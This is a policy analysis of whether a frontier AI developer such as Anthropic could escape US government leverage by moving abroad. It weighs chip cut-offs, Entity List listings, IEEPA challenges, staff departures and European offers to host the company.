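A developer with better methods could get the same results with less compute, and it could keep serving some existing customers with the chips it had. But its rivals would also be improving their methods, and its lead would have to be enormous to make up for a twentyfold gap in compute.

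### Objections

Redwood argues that the US government letting Nvidia sell advanced chips to China doesn't mean it would let an American company move to London. It says chip sales leave the profits in the United States and spread American technology, while a company's departure would do neither. It adds that the government can tighten chip sales later but would find it hard to make a company come back.

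That last point is hard to reconcile with the rest of Redwood's case. If a cut-off would ruin the developer, the government could use one after the move to force it back, much as ZTE had to accept American terms within three months. The point about profits is stronger, but it leaves out the American companies that a cut-off would hurt. Amazon, Google and Microsoft would lose one of their largest customers, and Amazon and Google would also lose much of their investment in Anthropic. They would presumably lobby against a cut-off, and even harder against the move itself. While compute was scarce, though, they could resell the capacity fairly easily.

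Redwood's other evidence of political will is mostly indirect. It cites support in both parties for chip controls, the government's purchase of about a tenth of Intel, and the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan, which calls AI dominance a national security imperative. The June order to Anthropic is stronger evidence, because officials restricted foreigners' access to a leading developer's best models over a disputed flaw. The same officials would be unlikely to ignore the whole company leaving.

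A company could also move its headquarters abroad and keep renting data centres in Virginia. This would be legal under current rules and might be a sensible way to save tax or please foreign customers, but the US government could still restrict the developer's access to compute. Leicht, in *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*, calls frontier developers "fairly thin wrappers around available compute" and thinks the Trump administration could easily restrict remote access for a now-foreign company or its US subsidiary. Doing so through export rules would be harder than Leicht suggests, because it is disputed whether they cover renting at all, but sanctions would probably work.

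Staff are much harder to stop. The government cannot normally prevent a US citizen from taking a job in Paris, and former Meta and Google DeepMind researchers founded Mistral there without any American order against the company. A new French firm would start out unlisted and could buy Rubins without a licence. Redwood replies that the employees could not bring the weights, the money or the chips, and that what they remember would not be enough to compete. That last claim is a guess. A few hundred of the best researchers know a lot about what works, which could save a new firm years of failed experiments. The firm would still have to raise tens of billions of dollars and wait for accelerators, and BIS could list it too if most of a leading laboratory's staff joined.

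### What the courting governments have offered

European politicians have been keen to invite Anthropic. In March 2026 Matthias Mieves, a Social Democratic member of the German parliament, proposed offering the company a base in Berlin, Munich or Paris, along with European investors and a guaranteed partnership, according to DW's *AI* (2026). Mieves himself thought the plan was unlikely to work, and Daniel Abbou, who heads Germany's AI industry association, called it a "very, very nice idea" but unrealistic, because Anthropic depends on American investors and cloud companies.

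Britain's more modest proposals range from a larger London office to a second stock market listing, according to The Manila Times' *Britain woos Anthropic expansion after US defense clash, FT says* (2026). Neither would move the parent company. After the June order, Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, Alexander Pröll, asked the European Commission to explore establishing Anthropic in the EU. He did not say how, according to Reuters' *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access*. The Commission responded mildly to the order, with its spokesperson saying that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners", according to Euronews (2026).

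None of these offers came with enough compute. Leicht counts roughly 57,000 accelerators in the EU's entire public supercomputing programme, compared with about a million Trainium2 chips for Anthropic at a single Amazon project. The chips differ in performance, but not by enough to make up for an eighteenfold difference in number. France's most ambitious private project, a one-gigawatt supercomputer, was still only a preliminary agreement when he wrote in March, and he expected the EU's planned "AI gigafactories" to open no earlier than 2028. A host could build faster with a leading developer as a customer, but it would need Nvidia's chips to fill the data centres. The host could also retaliate against Washington, though the allies' best countermeasures would hurt their own chip companies.

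The developer might turn to the courts, where an order under IEEPA would be easier to challenge than an Entity List entry. IEEPA requires a threat that comes largely from outside the United States, and it would be odd to describe a company that was in San Francisco a month earlier as a foreign threat. Judges also recently limited the president's use of IEEPA when they ruled against his tariffs. Redwood responds, probably correctly, that tariffs are taxes, while the law does allow the president to block transactions.

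A developer might do better by arguing that the government was punishing it for its opinions, since Anthropic won one of its two cases over the "supply chain risk" label with that argument. But one victory may have little effect. HackerNoon's *London Is Coming for Anthropic* reports that hours after Judge Rita Lin first blocked the label, a Pentagon official wrote that it was still "in full force and effect" under a separate law.

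How much a lawsuit could help depends on whether the developer owns its chips. A developer with its own accelerators could spend six months in court and lose perhaps half its relative position. One that rented them would have no compute during the case unless a judge suspended the order within days.

### What the threat does before anyone uses it

In May 2023, Sam Altman said that OpenAI might stop operating in the European Union if it could not comply with the EU's AI law, but he withdrew the threat within days. OpenAI could have carried it out, since it would have lost customers but kept its compute. Redwood concludes that a threat to leave the United States would not be believable, so developers cannot use one to fend off regulation.

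Leicht also thinks that public offers from abroad harm the developer. The administration knows that Anthropic cannot leave, so an invitation gives the company no leverage, and Anthropic would have to publicly reject the offer to avoid looking disloyal. This seems right for a complete move. It applies equally to the proposal in CounterPunch, which urged AI companies in June to move somewhere "beyond the long reach of Uncle Sam" without explaining where they would get their chips.

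The power to cut off chips lets the government demand more of a developer before it becomes worthwhile for the developer to leave. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer is worth 100 in the United States and would be worth 60 in London with normal access to chips. Its owners would do better to leave if Washington imposed demands that cost it more than 40. If Washington can cut off the chips and reduce the London company's value to 10, it can impose demands costing up to 90. Washington has this leverage even if no developer ever tries to leave, and it can be used to impose sensible safety rules as well as abusive demands.

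Developers still have other ways to bargain. American businesses and agencies rely on their models, as the protests against the June order showed, and developers can decide where to build their next data centres. Leicht recommends that allied governments try to attract a sizeable minority of American developers' compute and business instead of poaching a whole company. Such a shift is legal now that BIS has repealed the requirement to keep half of a company's AI compute in the United States. Redwood expects even a gradual move to provoke a backlash. That is likely if the company presents the move as an escape, but US developers already build abroad without much objection.

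The greater danger is that officials use the power against a company they dislike. According to Rahman's *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* (2026), Anthropic warns in its prospectus that government bodies could "disproportionately or selectively" target it because of its views on AI policy, through investigations, licensing restrictions or action against its employees' visas. Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the company also tells investors that measures like the June order could happen again. Companies list even unlikely risks in a prospectus, partly to avoid lawsuits, so the warning is not a forecast, but two of the events behind it had already happened that year.

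Cutting off chips would also be easier than most other ways of controlling a company. Redwood points out that a president generally cannot seize a private business without Congress, and that the parts of the Defense Production Act that might have allowed it have expired. The government can add a company to the Entity List without Congress or a hearing. Officials who wanted to punish a developer could also act before it moved, because BIS could try to list its foreign subsidiaries. The data centres the developer had built abroad as insurance would then be the first to lose their supply of chips.
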